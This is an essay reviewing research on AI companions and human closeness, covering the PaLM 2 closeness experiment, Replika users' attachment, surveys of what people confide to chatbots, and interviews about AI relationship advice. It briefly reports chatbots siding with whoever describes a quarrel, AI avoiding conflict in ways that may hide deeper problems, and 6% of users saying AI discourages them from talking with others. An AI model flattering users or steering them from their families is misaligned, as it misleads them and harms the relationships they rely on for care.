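In Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues' *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), 492 university students exchanged written answers with an unfamiliar partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers came either from six real students or from PaLM 2, a Google model now several generations old, which had answered as six invented students. Some participants discussed everyday subjects, and others discussed personal subjects such as their most treasured memory.

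When the topics were personal and participants believed their partner was human, they rated their closeness to the AI partner 4.48 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for the human partner. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, feelings and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. On everyday topics, the difference in closeness disappeared and possibly reversed.

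The researchers had prepared all the answers in advance, so they didn't depend on what a participant wrote. People grew close to a partner that had no model of them. A system can evidently gain a friend's standing without predicting anything about its user.

Participants felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI system (3.72 compared with 4.17), whether or not the partner was one, and wrote shorter answers to it. The paper's full title says that AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human". Based on its published averages, the AI's lead was 0.63 points when participants thought they were talking to a human and about 0.05 when they thought they were talking to an AI system. But if the label made no difference to the lead, a change this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so the data don't justify "only".

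### Feeling closer to an app than to a best friend

In 2024, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported that users of the companion chatbot Replika felt closer to it than to their best human friend.

The people who still use an app are mostly those who like it. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people try a companion app, and 100 of them come to feel closer to it than to their best friend. Of those 100, 80 keep using it, while only 45 of the other 900 do. A researcher who surveys the 125 remaining users would find that 64% feel closer to the app than to their best friend, although only 10% of the people who tried it ever did.

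Selection also occurs before anyone installs the app. People with few close relationships have more reason to try it, and their "best friend" may be someone they rarely see. If they rate the app highly relative to that friend, the rating could reflect the friend's distance more than the app's quality. De Freitas and colleagues' finding is good evidence that some people form strong attachments to AI companions, but it can't show how many people would do so or whether their friends lost anything as a result.

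### What people tell AI and not their families

In May 2026 Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes. The resulting report, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, Elon University, 2026), calls them AI companion users and puts them at 27% of adult internet users. The definition is broad and includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for amusement, personal advice or talking about their feelings, among other purposes.

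| What AI companion users said | Share |
|---|---|
| AI "understands me better than most people" | 39% |
| They have told AI things they would not tell other people | 39% |
| They consider their chatbot a friend | 31% |
| Their AI companion is at times more reliable than friends or family | 20% |
| They would rather talk with friends and family than with AI | 59% |
| They value conversations with both similarly | 27% |
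| They would rather talk with AI | 11% |
| AI at times discourages them from talking with other people | 6% |

The 39% who feel better understood by AI than by most people make up about one in ten adult internet users. They may still think that a close friend or spouse understands them better than AI does, because "most people" includes colleagues and neighbors. When survey respondents had to choose between AI and friends and family, more than five times as many chose friends and family as chose AI.

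The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) also published a selection of answers about what people tell AI and nobody else. Health, money, sex and trouble with relatives come up repeatedly. One respondent said they could "cry to it instead of bothering my husband". Another said AI understood them better because it has "not got preconceptions about who I am".

The person who gave that last answer felt understood by a system because it knew less about them than other people did. Knowing his wife for twenty years may make a husband better at predicting her choices but worse at listening when she is trying to change.

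More worryingly, several respondents had told a chatbot about depression or suicidal thoughts that they hid from their families, sometimes to avoid worrying them. Their families, who were in the best position to help, then lacked the information to do so.

*Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes research in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organization. More than a third of the young people had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This is unsurprising, since most people have a relative they would never confide in.

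Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used an AI companion, they would make up only about 7 of the 33 percentage points, so at least 26 of the 33, or nearly four in five companion users, also had a strong in-person friendship.

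Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, whether AI affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

Secrecy may matter more when somebody already has a partner. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* reports that 10% to 15% of young adults in relationships regularly interact with an AI romantic companion and typically hide it from their partner. Schroeder and Fishbach cite research in which people who concealed things from their partners were less satisfied and less committed. This is also a correlation, and people who are already unhappy may have more to hide.

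### Asking AI how to talk to a partner

People also use AI to manage the relationships it might replace. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice on dealing with other people. With friends, partners and relatives, they mostly wanted AI to analyze the situation and suggest a strategy, and then wrote or spoke in their own words.

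Several people said they preferred AI's advice because friends always take your side. They saw AI as a neutral third party, although ordinary chatbots often side with whoever is describing the quarrel. One man felt that asking AI for help, unlike asking a person, did not leave him owing a favor. But many turned to AI only as a last resort, in one case after being dissatisfied with other people's answers, so AI had not replaced human advisers.

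The advice sometimes brought families closer. A woman who had lost her money to a scam thought her parents blamed her. The AI suggested they were probably worried. She explained to them how she felt, and has since told them more about her life. A blind man was heartbroken when his parents would not let him attend his grandfather's funeral, because he thought they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested they feared the grief would overwhelm him, and he became more willing to talk to them.

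The AI knew the parents only through their children's accounts, so both explanations were guesses. Generous guesses like these will often be right in a loving family, and even a wrong one may start a useful conversation. But if a parent or partner is cruel, they could keep someone in a harmful situation. A few of Wan and Hwang's interviewees worried that AI's tendency to avoid conflict could hide deeper problems.

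One woman sometimes felt as if her partner were "dating the AI" and not her. This worry grows stronger the better the AI's guidance works. If a man loves his girlfriend for tact that came from a chatbot, she has reason to doubt that he knows her, however happy he is. Another participant wondered whether people would accept her if she stopped using AI and they saw the real her.

Most participants, though, said they would welcome a partner's use of AI as a sign of effort. One almost cried when she learned that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her. A few called it a shortcut or a perfunctory act. These reactions are probably more favorable than most people's would be, because everyone in the study used AI this way themselves, and the researchers did not interview the people on the receiving end. In an experiment in *People choose to receive human empathy*, readers found replies labeled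 as human less empathetic the more they suspected that AI had edited them.

About half of the participants saw little or no effect on their relationships, yet most of them kept using AI, partly to calm down or to get through a particular conversation. The other half found that it helped, and they tended to use it less over time, often because they had learned to manage on their own. *Human 2.0?*, a review, describes a randomized trial in which AI suggestions helped participants express more empathy to people seeking emotional support, particularly participants who had found this difficult. There was no sign that they relied on the tool too much.

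### Displacement or supplement

AI displaces friends and family if people confide in them or see them less than they would without it. It supplements them if people tell it things they would never have told friends and family, or use it at times they would never have spent with them.

Much of the survey evidence is consistent with AI supplementing friends and family rather than replacing them. Someone who tells a chatbot what she "would not tell other people" is, by her own account, not confiding any less in her husband. Most young people with an AI companion also have a strong friendship, and most adult companion users prefer talking with friends and family. But these surveys describe a single point in time, and displacement would be gradual. After a year of telling her chatbot about her worries at work, a woman may count them among the things she wouldn't tell other people, although she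 used to tell her husband.

The studies that follow people over time are short. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness over the course of a week. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people.

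The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but not how much people used the chatbot. Heavy use may have drawn people away from their friends, or people with less company may have chatted more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much people would have socialized without one. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens to a marriage or an old friendship.

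AI may take over some of the role of friends and family, partly because it makes it easy to avoid troubling anyone. A man who dislikes owing favors and a woman who would rather not bother her husband are both being considerate, but friends and spouses also keep up with each other through small requests and confidences. A husband who no longer hears about his wife's worries will know less about her, and she may notice and feel less known by him.

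In a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people's disclosures to a model grew faster when it remembered earlier conversations. If a woman tells her assistant more each month and her husband less, the assistant's predictions of her will improve while her husband's get worse, even if the model never changes. If a test at the end of the year found that the assistant predicted her better, part of its lead would come from what she had stopped telling her husband.
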